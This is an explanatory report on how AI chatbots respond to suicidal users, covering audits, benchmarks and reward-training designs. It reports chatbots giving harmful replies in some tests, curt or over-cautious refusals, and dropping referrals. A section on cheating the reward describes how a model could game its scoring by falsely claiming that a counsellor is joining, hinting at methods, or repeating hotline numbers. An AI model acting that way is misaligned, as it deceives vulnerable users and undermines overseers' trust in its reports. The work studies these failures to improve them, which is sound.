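None of the three chatbots directly answered a very-high-risk question, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. Between those extremes, the level of risk made little difference. ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions 78 per cent of the time and low-risk questions 73 per cent, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. Yet it often deflected a harmless question about the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. When it suggested a hotline, it gave an outdated number.

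That was in October 2024. Stamatis and colleagues later asked three of OpenAI's GPT-5 models the same questions. The table gives the share of direct answers.

| Model | Very low risk | High risk | Very high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 100% | 78% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 34% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 79% | 14% |
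| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 56% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 answered high-risk questions much less often than GPT-4o mini, but GPT-5.1 returned to GPT-4o mini's rate. Only five questions counted as high-risk, so one question that a model always answers adds 20 percentage points to its rate. Asking that question 100 times measures the model's consistency but doesn't make up for having so few questions. GPT-5.1's 14 per cent in the last column came almost entirely from one question.

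The mental health chatbot Ash never directly answered a high-risk question. But it also directly answered only 5 per cent of the very-low-risk ones, so its caution had little to do with how risky a question was.

In *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in the middle range across several studies. In one study, chatbots judging descriptions of suicidal veterans rated the most urgent cases lower than clinicians did and the least urgent cases higher. GPT-4o recommended hospital for everyone.

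The 30-question test counts a curt refusal, a canned message and a thoughtful safe completion all as "not direct", so a chatbot could get a perfect score on the dangerous questions and still treat the person badly.

### The Center for Countering Digital Hate's 120 prompts

In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, published *The Illusion of AI Safety*, which compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o. The group sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 gave 63 harmful replies and GPT-4o 52. GPT-5 also encouraged the user to continue in 99 per cent of its replies, against 9 per cent for GPT-4o.

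MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) summarises the NGO's report as arguing that GPT-5's safe completions prevent unsafe output less well than the earlier refusals did. If that is right, it is a serious objection to continuing the conversation. The argument is supported by the finding that GPT-5 often put its warnings right next to the risky content, which a safe completion is supposed to leave out.

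But a gap of 11 replies in 120 could easily be chance if each reply counts as a separate trial. GPT-5 also differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of safe completions.

OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect an early October update, and that the group had used GPT-5 through the API rather than ChatGPT, which has further safeguards (Landymore, *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*).

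Stamatis and colleagues reran these prompts too, and their results weaken OpenAI's first point. GPT-5.1 gave harmful replies to the self-harm and suicide prompts 44 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.2 29 per cent of the time, although both models are newer than the one the group had tested. The rerun also used the API, so OpenAI's second point still applies.

The rerun also raises questions about the Center for Countering Digital Hate's result. GPT-5 gave harmful replies to only 12 per cent of the self-harm and suicide prompts and 31 per cent of those on substance abuse, its worst topic, whereas the group had reported 53 per cent overall. Either the model had changed or the two teams defined "harmful" differently. Since either could shift the results this much, the difference between 63 and 52 is too small to support an argument about refusals.

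### What OpenAI's scores count

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published on 27 October 2025, compares the 15 August version of GPT-5 with the one released on 3 October. The self-harm score rose from 0.874 to 0.933 on prompts involving intent and from 0.805 to 0.890 on prompts involving instructions.

An AI grader produces these scores by checking each reply for anything that OpenAI's policy forbids. A score of 0.890 means that 11 per cent of replies contained something forbidden, down from 19.5 per cent in August. In both categories, the update cut failures by a little under half. OpenAI built the test around cases its models were handling badly, so ordinary users would see such failures far less often.

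"Sorry, I can't help with that" would presumably pass because it contains nothing forbidden. The score measures whether the limits held, which matters a great deal, but not whether the response helped the person.

OpenAI tested the October version of its model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. It reported that its automated graders found 91 per cent of the replies in line with the behaviour it wants, up from 77 per cent. Clinicians also compared the October version with GPT-4o and found that it gave 52 per cent fewer undesired answers. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so a model is unlikely to satisfy all of them.

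OpenAI also reported "over 95% reliability" in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. The announcement doesn't specify whether that means 95 per cent of conversations or of replies, which matters for a person who talks for hours. If each reply had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, about 64 per cent of 20-reply conversations would include a failure, compared with 5 per cent if the figure is per conversation.

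Common Sense Media (2025) found in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had become significantly better at responding to explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm, but it still judged all four unsafe for teenagers across the full range of mental health conditions.

### After the person says no

Nepal and colleagues audited how chatbots respond after they first refer a user to outside help. In September 2026, the researchers ran 2,550 conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation began with one of 15 messages expressing a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide or an intention to act. The simulated user turned down outside help for as long as the chatbot recommended it, up to ten times. The conversation then changed subject and ended with ten lines about medieval history.

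Of the first replies, 99.7 per cent included a referral, nearly always to a named service, and 73 per cent also asked about the person's safety. Every chatbot would have scored well in an audit that covered only first replies.

The chatbots varied widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after users refused it. Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. The researchers counted even a passing mention of 988 or a friend as a recommendation, so a chatbot with an average near zero had usually stopped mentioning other people altogether.

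| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Asked about safety | Advised putting dangerous things out of reach | Asked about obstacles | Recommended help again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 97% | 95% | 2% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 97% | 65% | 1% | 83% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0% | 98% | 66% | 1% | 34% |
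| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 80% | 4% | 12% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 91% | 14% | 4% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 29% | 0% | 76% |

The first and last columns are shares of conversations. The others are shares of the replies that followed a refusal.

Claude Opus 5.5 looks better in the last column than on its persistence score. It stopped suggesting outside help as soon as the user declined, but in three-quarters of conversations it raised the subject again later, even though the user had moved on to discussing castles. ChatGPT's default model did so in only a third.

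The chatbots were somewhat more persistent when the user seemed to be in greater danger. They held out for 1.26 more refusals when the user had expressed an intention to act than when the user had only wished to be dead, and they were more likely to bring up help again later. Even so, in nearly a third of the conversations that began with an intention to act, the chatbot never recommended help again after the subject changed.

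Nepal and colleagues tested five models alongside their immediate predecessors, and in every pair the newer one was less persistent. The two OpenAI lines changed most, with persistence falling by about half, and nothing better seems to have replaced it. GPT-6 Sol advised people to put dangerous things out of reach less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and after the change of subject it asked about safety in 38 per cent of its replies, compared with 60 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer version of Claude Opus, by contrast, gave more advice about dangerous objects than its predecessor and returned to the subject of outside help more often.

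### Why dropping the subject and repeating the number both fail

The first refusal in the script was "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." This doesn't show whether the danger has passed. According to research that Nepal and colleagues cite, people with worse symptoms are usually less willing to look for help. A chatbot that drops the subject after one refusal will therefore drop it most often with the people who most need someone else to know about the danger.

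Repeating the number has a different problem, because the person already has it. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote 1,491 replies to refusals and no two were identical, which rules out a filter showing fixed text. To the user, though, the replies would still read much like a canned message with the words rearranged. The model offered to continue the conversation in fewer than 1 per cent of them.

The chatbot would do better to accept the refusal for the moment and ask about it, for example by saying, "We can keep talking. Is it something about calling that puts you off, or have you tried it before?" It can use the answer to decide whether to address a fear of the police, say, or suggest a text line. It can then return to the subject when something new comes up, which is less irritating than raising it in every message.

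Only 2 per cent of the replies that urged outside help asked about obstacles to getting it. Some others guessed at an obstacle and addressed it, for instance by saying that a service was free and confidential, but the researchers did not count these as asking. The chatbots could have asked, because some of the scripted refusals gave a reason, such as "No one has or will understand me", that would probably lead a friend to ask what had happened.

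One limitation of the script was that the simulated user never responded to a good question. A chatbot that asked what was wrong with calling just received the next refusal. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested which way of continuing leads more people to get help, and the trials on Koko and the Dutch helpline site gave only mixed support for asking about obstacles.

The finding that less persistent chatbots more often presented themselves as the person's support also needs some caution. An AI model coded the replies, and it agreed with the human checker least often on this behaviour. In a sample of 200 replies, it found the behaviour in 35 per cent, while three other AI models found it in 15 to 28 per cent. The link remained when the researchers looked only at replies to the first refusal, so it is probably real, but its strength is uncertain.

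### A chatbot that stopped inviting people to go on

A chatbot can also withdraw without refusing anything. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), Judd, Vaz and colleagues asked 43 American therapists and trainees to play five fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, one per message, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a stay in a psychiatric hospital. The participants worded the disclosures themselves and judged each reply before writing the next message.

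The model was OLMo-2-32b, which the Allen Institute for AI released with its training data so that other researchers can look for the causes of its behaviour. It nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the person to reach out to someone. But according to Sentio University's *New Sentio Research*, only 14 per cent of the model's 829 replies invited the person to keep talking about what they had disclosed, and it was about one-sixth as likely to do this by the seventh message as at the first.

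The model was erratic in other ways. It named the risk about 85 per cent of the time when the first disclosure was past self-harm without suicidal intent, but only 27 per cent of the time when the first disclosure was past suicidal thoughts. It mentioned a specific service, such as a crisis line, in 41 per cent of replies, and did so far more often after someone disclosed a past suicide attempt than after someone expressed hopelessness.

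The experiment can't establish whether the model stopped inviting people to continue because the risk was mounting or because the conversation was getting long. Every message added a risk factor, so risk and length increased together. Seven-message chats with no signs of risk would have shown which it was.

Current chatbots may do the opposite. In tests by Nepal and colleagues, 14 of the 17 chatbots offered to continue in at least 82 per cent of their replies to refusals. The comparison is loose because Judd and colleagues counted only invitations to discuss the risk itself, while Nepal and colleagues counted any assurance that the chat could go on. The user in the Nepal tests had also asked to keep talking.

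Researchers also disagree about whether an invitation to continue is good. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted such invitations against GPT-5, while Judd and colleagues treated their absence as a hazard. Both can be right, because the effect depends on what the chatbot is inviting the person to do. Asking "Would you like more detail?" after giving dangerous information makes things worse. After a disclosure, though, a therapist might ask "Would you like to tell me what happened?" A test that only counts invitations will score these two questions the same way.

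### What all these tests leave out

The users in these tests were either scripted or played by therapists. Their messages were mostly clear and grammatical, and the scripted user never got angry, changed their mind or went silent. The conversations were also short. Those run by Nepal and colleagues averaged about 16 replies, whereas some of the people whose families later sued had talked to a chatbot for months.

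All the outside tests with reported access details used an API or a research interface, without the banners and filters of the consumer apps. Leaving these out could make a chatbot look worse than it is. On Claude.ai, a person might still see a crisis banner when the chatbot's reply no longer mentioned outside help. But many smaller apps run on the same models with few additions, and the API results may be more realistic for their users.

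Nepal and colleagues also did not check the replies for information about suicide methods. Their audit examined what the chatbots did to connect people with help, so it doesn't show whether the limits on sharing such information held. Stamatis and colleagues tried a published set of persistent, multi-message attempts to extract this information, and the GPT-5 models resisted nearly all of them. However, companies can prepare for a published test, and a distressed person may approach the limits by accident in a way no researcher has documented.

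The largest omission is the effect on people. A reply that loses marks may still help someone, as one of the real conversations in the Ash audit suggests. Ash talked a user through an urge to self-harm without giving any crisis resources, so the researchers recorded a failure. The user left feedback that the urge had gone away, which a checklist would not have captured. One comment doesn't prove that the reply was safe, and the urge might not have passed another time.

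### How to find out whether continuing is safe

Detecting rare failures takes very large tests. If researchers run *n* conversations and find no dangerous reply, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. After 2,550 conversations without a dangerous reply, the rate could still be as high as 0.12 per cent. Among the 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal thinking on ChatGPT, that would be about 1,400 people. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, a company would need some 300,000 long conversations without a dangerous reply, in the product that people use. AI models can play the users on that scale, provided the simulated users answer questions and sometimes change their minds.

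Tests with simulated users will still miss some things, so independent clinicians would also need to read real conversations from general chatbots, including a random sample of those that triggered no filter. Stamatis and colleagues did part of this for Ash. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the records to do it for far more people, though they would have to protect the privacy of people at their most vulnerable.

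A chatbot might be a poor source of support in a crisis even if it never broke a rule. To test this, researchers could take people who have declined a referral and randomly give them either a hand-over offer that ends the chat or a limited conversation in which the chatbot asks what is keeping them from accepting help. A week later, the researchers would ask the participants how they were and whether they had talked to another person. If those who kept chatting had talked to other people at least as often and felt no worse, there would be a strong case for continuing. If they had mostly talked to the chatbot instead, ending the chat would be the better policy, however well the chatbot behaved.

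## How behaviour at the block could be trained

Training largely determines whether a model answers a suicidal person with a curt refusal, a paragraph of sympathy or a phone number. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to the same message, a scoring program gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A company that wants its chatbot to keep talking within limits therefore needs to reward replies both for staying within those limits and for continuing the conversation.

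### Written rules in place of rankings

Companies have usually based the reward on people's rankings of possible replies. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that when people ranked replies to self-harm messages for OpenAI, some favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Fixing a mistake like this often means collecting new rankings, which is slow and expensive.

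Rule-Based Rewards, which OpenAI developed for GPT-4, add written rules to the rankings. An AI grader checks each reply against short yes-or-no statements, such as whether it contains an apology or criticises the user. The reward is then

total reward = score from human rankings + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ,

where each φ is a feature of the reply, usually the probability that one of the statements is true of it, and each w is a weight. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights so that an ideal reply would outscore a clumsy one, and a clumsy one would outscore one with forbidden content.

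Under these rules, a request for advice on committing a crime called for a hard refusal, meaning a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Self-harm called for a softer refusal that acknowledges how the person feels. If someone asked for a story in which a character dies by suicide, the model was supposed to write it.

The soft-refusal class also included the message "I've been so sad lately, I want to end it all". This person hasn't asked for anything, so there is nothing to refuse. Mu and colleagues define a soft refusal loosely enough to allow a reply that only offers support, but a grader that rewards declining could teach the model to turn away someone who discloses suicidal thoughts.

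The model trained with the rules scored 97.1 on a combined measure of avoiding unsafe content and not refusing safe requests, higher than a model trained on human safety rankings (91.7) and one with no safety training (95.8). The test used 283 requests that the model should have answered and 70 that called for a hard refusal. None called for a soft refusal, so the scores don't measure how well the model replies to people in distress.

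The mix of training examples can matter as much as the rules. The style of the soft refusals was poor at first, when the training included only about a quarter as many prompts for soft refusals as for full answers. When the researchers raised the number to match, the style improved and the other safety measures did not get worse. An earlier model, trained on human rankings, had refused every safe request in the test because too few of the rankings showed a refusal as the wrong answer.

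Two of the 2024 rules were to apologise briefly and to avoid judgemental language. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, tested 16 models from six families and found that apologies had nearly disappeared. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 0 to 4 per cent. Refusals about suicide and self-harm were the most caring of any category, but about 40 per cent still presented the request as wrong. That figure probably rests on few prompts, and it counts calling an act harmful as a judgement, even when it is said kindly. A safety filter blocked the request in 2 per cent of all cases. Li and colleagues call this "a maximally bare refusal" and leave it out of their analysis.

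### Safe-completion training step by step

Rule-Based Rewards still sorted requests into ones to refuse and ones to answer. OpenAI's two-stage safe-completion method judges the reply instead.

In the first stage, the model learns from examples. Engineers take a prompt on a sensitive subject, attach the company's written policy for that subject and have a reasoning model consult the policy before it answers. A second model then discards unsafe answers. The engineers remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

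*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) includes a short self-harm policy of this type. The policy requires the model to refuse to give instructions for self-harm, write with compassion, and suggest helplines and professional support. It has no rule for responding to someone who has already turned down a helpline.

The examples teach the model three ways to respond. If the request is harmless, the model answers it in full. If part of it is restricted, the model gives general guidance without the dangerous detail. If it can't safely help with any part, it declines, briefly explains why and offers something constructive.

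The second stage is reinforcement learning. One scoring model rates how helpful each reply is and another rates how safe it is, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety.

A model can help directly, by doing what the person asked, or indirectly, by supporting their wellbeing with a clear explanation and good alternatives. When someone asks for a way to die, the model can safely give only indirect help. The scores below are invented.

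| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Supportive reply that withholds the harmful part | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Helpful but unsafe reply | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

The supportive reply scores highest by a wide margin. But the unsafe reply also scores higher than the bare refusal, and would whenever its safety score was above about 0.11. OpenAI's design gives severe or definite violations a safety score of zero, so a reply with clear instructions for suicide should earn nothing. The danger is that the grader treats a partial hint as borderline and scores it above the refusal. For suicide methods, it would be safer to score replies as either safe or unsafe, with nothing in between.

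### What the results cover

OpenAI tested the method by comparing two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training, one trained on safe completions and the other on refusals. Between three and five people independently compared the two models' replies to each of 2,000 prompts. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30 per cent, with the rest tied. The safe-completion model's share of clearly unsafe replies was a third lower.

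This is good evidence that the method makes replies more helpful without making them less safe, because the reviewers used their own judgement and did not see OpenAI's policy. OpenAI's automated helpfulness scores are weaker evidence, since a hard refusal gets the lowest mark by definition.

All 2,000 prompts concerned illicit behaviour, though. A larger automated test used about 9,000 prompts, and OpenAI reported the results for illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, but not for self-harm. A reviewer can tell whether an answer about fireworks is useful by reading it, but the usefulness of a reply to a suicidal person depends largely on what they do afterwards, which neither the reviewers nor the scoring models could see.

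OpenAI has since extended the approach to suicide and self-harm. More than 170 clinicians contributed to its October 2025 update, some by writing ideal replies for the model to learn from. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that further training had improved safe responses by 50 per cent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39 per cent when the warning signs were spread over separate conversations. A 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent or from 60 to 90, depending on the starting rate. The tests measured whether the model noticed danger and gave the intended reply, so they don't show what happened when a filter cut that reply off.

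### Oyster-I and the limits of refusing less

Alibaba has built a model for people who ask risky questions without meaning harm, including people in distress. *Oyster-I* (2025) argues that refusing these users may push them to keep trying or to move to a less restricted service. Before answering a risky message, the model reasons about what the person needs, what kind of risk there is, which safety rules apply and what kind of reply would suit. Alibaba trained it on preferred examples of this reasoning.

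On Alibaba's own test of constructive replies, Oyster-I scored 0.5627, behind GPT-5 at 0.6075 but ahead of the other open-source models. It replied safely to 93.94 per cent of the high-risk questions, compared with 79.00 per cent for GPT-5. These results are only a rough guide to how the model would treat a suicidal person, because Alibaba wrote both the test and the scoring formula, and the test also covers subjects such as misinformation.

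Teaching this kind of reply may not take many examples. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) included 524 self-harm examples in a larger training set, and AI judges preferred the resulting replies to those of a filtered model in 70 to 83 per cent of comparisons. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's decision to refuse but steers the wording towards explanation and safe alternatives.

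*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) shows why training a model not to refuse people in distress would be a mistake, because the replies can also be faulty. The paper tested eight models on posts by people describing suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including 1,504 from a Reddit support forum. Phi-4-mini refused most often, declining to engage with 21 to 28 per cent of the posts, depending on the collection, while most of the models almost never refused. Yet an AI judge found at least one fault in 18 to 64 per cent of the replies to the Reddit posts, depending on the model. The main fault was paying too little attention to what the person had disclosed.

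In two of the models, Goel and colleagues then suppressed refusal by removing, while the model was writing, a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They had located this pattern using examples unrelated to suicide. The models engaged more often, but their replies were not reliably safer and were sometimes riskier. Telling a model that a post expressed suicidal thoughts had much the same effect.

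A response protocol written with clinicians worked better, reducing both refusals and faults. It sorts messages into three levels of concern and sets out how to acknowledge the disclosure, check on immediate safety and help the person find support. The researchers put the protocol in the prompt without any training, so a small company that can't retrain a model could do the same now. A company that trains its own models could use such a protocol as the written policy in the first stage of safe-completion training. The evidence comes from single posts and an AI judge, but it suggests a model needs to learn what to do instead of refusing.

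### A proposal for interrupted answers

All of this training concerns replies that the model gets to finish. The rest of this section describes a proposal for training what the model writes after a filter cuts it off. Nobody seems to have tested the whole proposal, although most of its parts exist.

The chatbot would learn from practice conversations in which another AI model plays the user. At some point the training software would stop the chatbot's reply, as a real filter does, sometimes before the first word and sometimes mid-sentence. The software would then give the chatbot a private note and ask it to write the next message. The note would contain the exact text still on the user's screen, the filter's reason for stopping the reply, the user's country and whether a counsellor is available to join. Without the on-screen text, the chatbot might refer to a sentence the user can no longer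 see.

Models have been trained through practice on this scale before. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Stanford and elsewhere trained language models using reinforcement learning with simulated psychiatric interviews, and *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) reports that the models got better at taking a history and planning care. The researchers still want outside safeguards and clinician supervision before any trial with real patients.

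Many of the simulated users should be people who trigger the block but aren't in danger, such as a novelist or a nurse asking about overdoses. If every interrupted user in training is suicidal, the model will learn to treat every interruption as a crisis. But the training shouldn't copy the real proportions, because users in danger are less common and the model needs plenty of practice with them.

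### What the model should write

A good continuation would acknowledge the interruption, say what the model is withholding and why, and offer a next step. Suppose the reply to the person who has felt hopeless for months stopped at "I want to". The model might continue:

"A safety check stopped my last message. You haven't done anything wrong by telling me this. I won't describe suicide methods, because that could put your life at risk, but we can keep talking. Are you safe right now? If you're in the US, you can call or text 988 at any time."

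The explanation makes clear that the person isn't at fault, as Ni and Yang's Compassionate Completion Standard does. It also has to be true, and the model can't determine why the filter acted unless the software passes on the reason. If the software's note gives no reason, the right answer is "I can't tell exactly why." A model trained only on examples with a neat explanation will probably make one up when none is given.

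Another approach is to train the model to change course before a filter needs to act. Li, Tang and colleagues, in *Beyond Safe Data*, insert short safety reflections into the text a model first learns from, so that it gets used to checking what has come before. If this worked in a live chat, the person would see the model change direction in its own words instead of seeing its response cut off. A company would still need the filter for when the model's check failed.

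### Scoring the whole conversation

Clinicians would write the scoring criteria, and an AI grader would apply them. *MetaRubric* (2026) already trains models this way on health conversations, with criteria from physicians that add or subtract points. Here, a response might earn points for asking about immediate danger or giving a phone number that works in the person's country. It would get no reward if it gave any information about a suicide method or claimed that the system had done something it hadn't.

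The practice conversations should continue after the simulated user says no to a referral, because the chatbots in the audit by Nepal and colleagues differed most at that point. The simulated users could give the reasons that Koko's users chose, such as fear of the police or only wanting to chat. Some should agree to contact someone after a good question, but others should keep refusing whatever the model writes, so that the model doesn't learn that pressing harder always works.

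The grader must then score every reply. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of crisis support, scores only the chatbot's last message in a longer conversation. That may be acceptable in a test, but a model trained on such a score could write something terrible in its second reply without lowering its score. *ResidencyRL* (2026), which trains models in simulated clinics, grades the full transcript and subtracts penalties for critical failures.

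The amount of clinical work looks manageable. Mu and colleagues labelled only 518 replies by hand to set up their grader, about as many as the self-harm examples Cao and colleagues used. Automated grading can be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that grading 50 training steps cost about $12 in a small experiment on following instructions. Grading long conversations would cost more, but clinicians' time would probably still be the main expense.

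### When the model may not write at all

Sometimes the filter will stop the continuation as well, or the model will be unavailable. Training can't help then, so the company needs a fixed screen, which it should write with clinicians and test with people who have been suicidal. It could read:

"This chat can't answer you right now. We have not contacted anyone for you. If you might hurt yourself, call or text 988 in the US, or contact someone who can be with you."

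The screen has no prompt to keep typing, because the app might not be able to answer. If a new chat would work, the screen should include a button that opens one. The test should check whether people understand, after one quick reading, that nobody is coming unless they contact someone.

### Replies that would cheat the reward

A model can earn a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. The false hand-over in Zane Shamblin's last conversation is the most worrying example of what a badly designed reward might encourage. The scores in this table are also invented.

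| What the model writes after an interruption | Helpfulness × safety | With the two cancelling faults |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, I can't continue." | 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The honest continuation above | 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.70 | 0.70 |
| "A counsellor is joining this chat now", when nobody is | 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.80 | 0 |
| Sympathy with a hint about a method | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0 |

Without the cancelling rule, a false promise of a transfer to a counsellor scores highest, because a real counsellor would be the most helpful option. A grader that receives only the prompt and the reply, as OpenAI's scoring models do, cannot check the promise. The grader therefore needs a record of what the software did, so that it can give full marks to a true announcement of a transfer and none to a false one.

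The model can cheat more easily with hotline text. If every mention of a crisis line earns a point, the model will learn to mention one in every reply, including its reply to the novelist. The point should depend on the number being right for the person's country. The model should also lose points for repeating the number after the person has declined it, unless their situation has changed or they ask for it again.

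A rising score can also mislead the company. In the Autorubric experiment, the average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then fell as training continued, while replies to a separate set of prompts became a third shorter. A check with a different AI grader gave a similar but inconclusive result. A company training for crisis conversations should have clinicians read sample replies throughout training, because shorter replies may leave out the question about safety.

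Penalising the model whenever the filter fires might teach it not to ask "Are you thinking about killing yourself?", because the question contains words that trigger the filter. To prevent this, the software could interrupt the reply at a random point and leave the grader to judge whether the reply was unsafe.

The reward also should not treat every mention of outside help as a kind of refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale whose worst level includes scolding the user, ending the conversation and threatening escalation. This is sensible for most subjects, but a grader might give the same rating to an honest warning that the app may alert a trusted contact.

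### Warmth and dependence

Dependence is harder to deal with, because the replies that cause it may each look excellent. Oyster-I's formula shows how a reward could encourage it:

constructive score = α × retention − β × risk,

where retention stands for the person's willingness to keep using the model, and α and β set how much each part counts. Alibaba assumes that people who are more satisfied with a reply are more likely to stay, and it gives risk the greater weight. For most questions, that is a reasonable stand-in for helpfulness.

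In a crisis, the best reply may be one that gets the person to close the app and wake their sister. Suppose the reward is a reply's retention score minus twice its risk score. If that reply scores 0.3 for retention and 0 for risk, its reward is 0.3. A tender reply that keeps the person confiding in the chatbot might score 0.9 for retention and 0.1 for risk, so its reward would be 0.7, the higher of the two. A company could avoid this by leaving retention out of the reward whenever a conversation turns to suicide.

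OpenAI directly trains ChatGPT to discourage users from depending on it. In one of OpenAI's example answers, ChatGPT tells someone who prefers it to people that it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them". OpenAI reports that 97 per cent of the October 2025 model's replies in difficult conversations about emotional reliance were as intended, up from 50 per cent for the previous version. But in another example answer from the same announcement, ChatGPT tells a frightened user with delusions, "You are not alone in this conversation," which is kind but also presents the chatbot as company.

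The company could train the model with simulated users who return night after night, and reward it for remembering whom they had planned to tell and asking how it went. This would be better than removing the warmth from its responses, which would bring back the cold refusals that people found shaming. A simulated user can't actually call a friend, so the company would have to find out from real users whether the training had led anyone to do so.

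## How behaviour at the block could be evaluated

A company can learn a lot from simulated conversations before it studies real users, as long as it scores more than whether the AI refused. Tests that count refusals have the same weakness as the 30-question test described earlier, because they pass a curt refusal, an empty speech bubble, and a caring reply that withholds a suicide method.

In *PsychEthicsBench*, Shen, Fong and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusing correlates with ethical behaviour. They gave 14 small models 2,612 questions based on the professional ethics of Australian psychologists and psychiatrists. An AI judge decided whether each reply was a refusal and, separately, whether it broke an ethical rule, for instance by claiming to come from a licensed clinician.

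Qwen2.5-14B refused 18 per cent of the questions, and 85 per cent of its replies passed the ethics check. Med42-Llama-8B refused 32 per cent, but only 37 per cent of its replies passed. SQPsychLLM-8B, a model trained for mental health, refused 1 per cent and had the lowest pass rate, 10 per cent, partly because about half its replies failed a basic quality check. The questions cover professional conduct in general, so the results are weak evidence about crises, but a model's refusal rate was a poor guide to the rest of its behaviour.

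### Scoring what a reply does for the person

*DistressBench*, which the data company Scale AI published in October 2026, gives credit for help as well as for restraint. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, on subjects including suicide planning, grief and psychosis. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all the others.

Each conversation has its own list of 6 to 20 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reply gives the 988 line. A clinician gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20. An AI model drafted most of the lists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5 per cent of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 more. The score for one reply is

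score = total weight of the criteria the reply meets / total weight of all the criteria.

The example below uses an invented, shortened list for the person who has felt hopeless for months.

| Criterion | Weight | Empty reply | Bare refusal | Sympathy only | Full supportive reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the suicidal thoughts | 15 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the 988 line | 18 | No | No | No | Yes |
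| Suggests a way to get through the next few minutes | 12 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Contains nothing harmful | 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | 50 | 0% | 10% | 40% | 100% |

A test for harmful content alone would pass all four replies. The empty reply gets no points even for harmlessness, because the researchers decided that silence is not a safe default for someone in crisis. A model's overall score is its average across all the conversations, each attempted three times.

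Three AI judges mark every criterion, and the majority decides. To check the judges, three clinicians marked the same replies in 75 of the conversations, giving 2,908 judgements to compare. Agreement between the AI panel and the clinicians averaged 0.73, where 1 is complete agreement, while the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.64. A panel of different AI judges ranked the models in almost the same order but scored them 4.5 percentage points lower on average, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores.

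### Results for 25 models

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4 per cent of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4 per cent. Replies approved by the clinicians met 98.7 per cent, but the clinicians could see the criteria when they wrote the replies. The models did much better at avoiding harm than at giving practical help.

| What the criteria cover | Median model | Best model |
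|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shaming or preaching | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Crisis resources the person can use | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation, meaning steps that reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Stating that the chatbot is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

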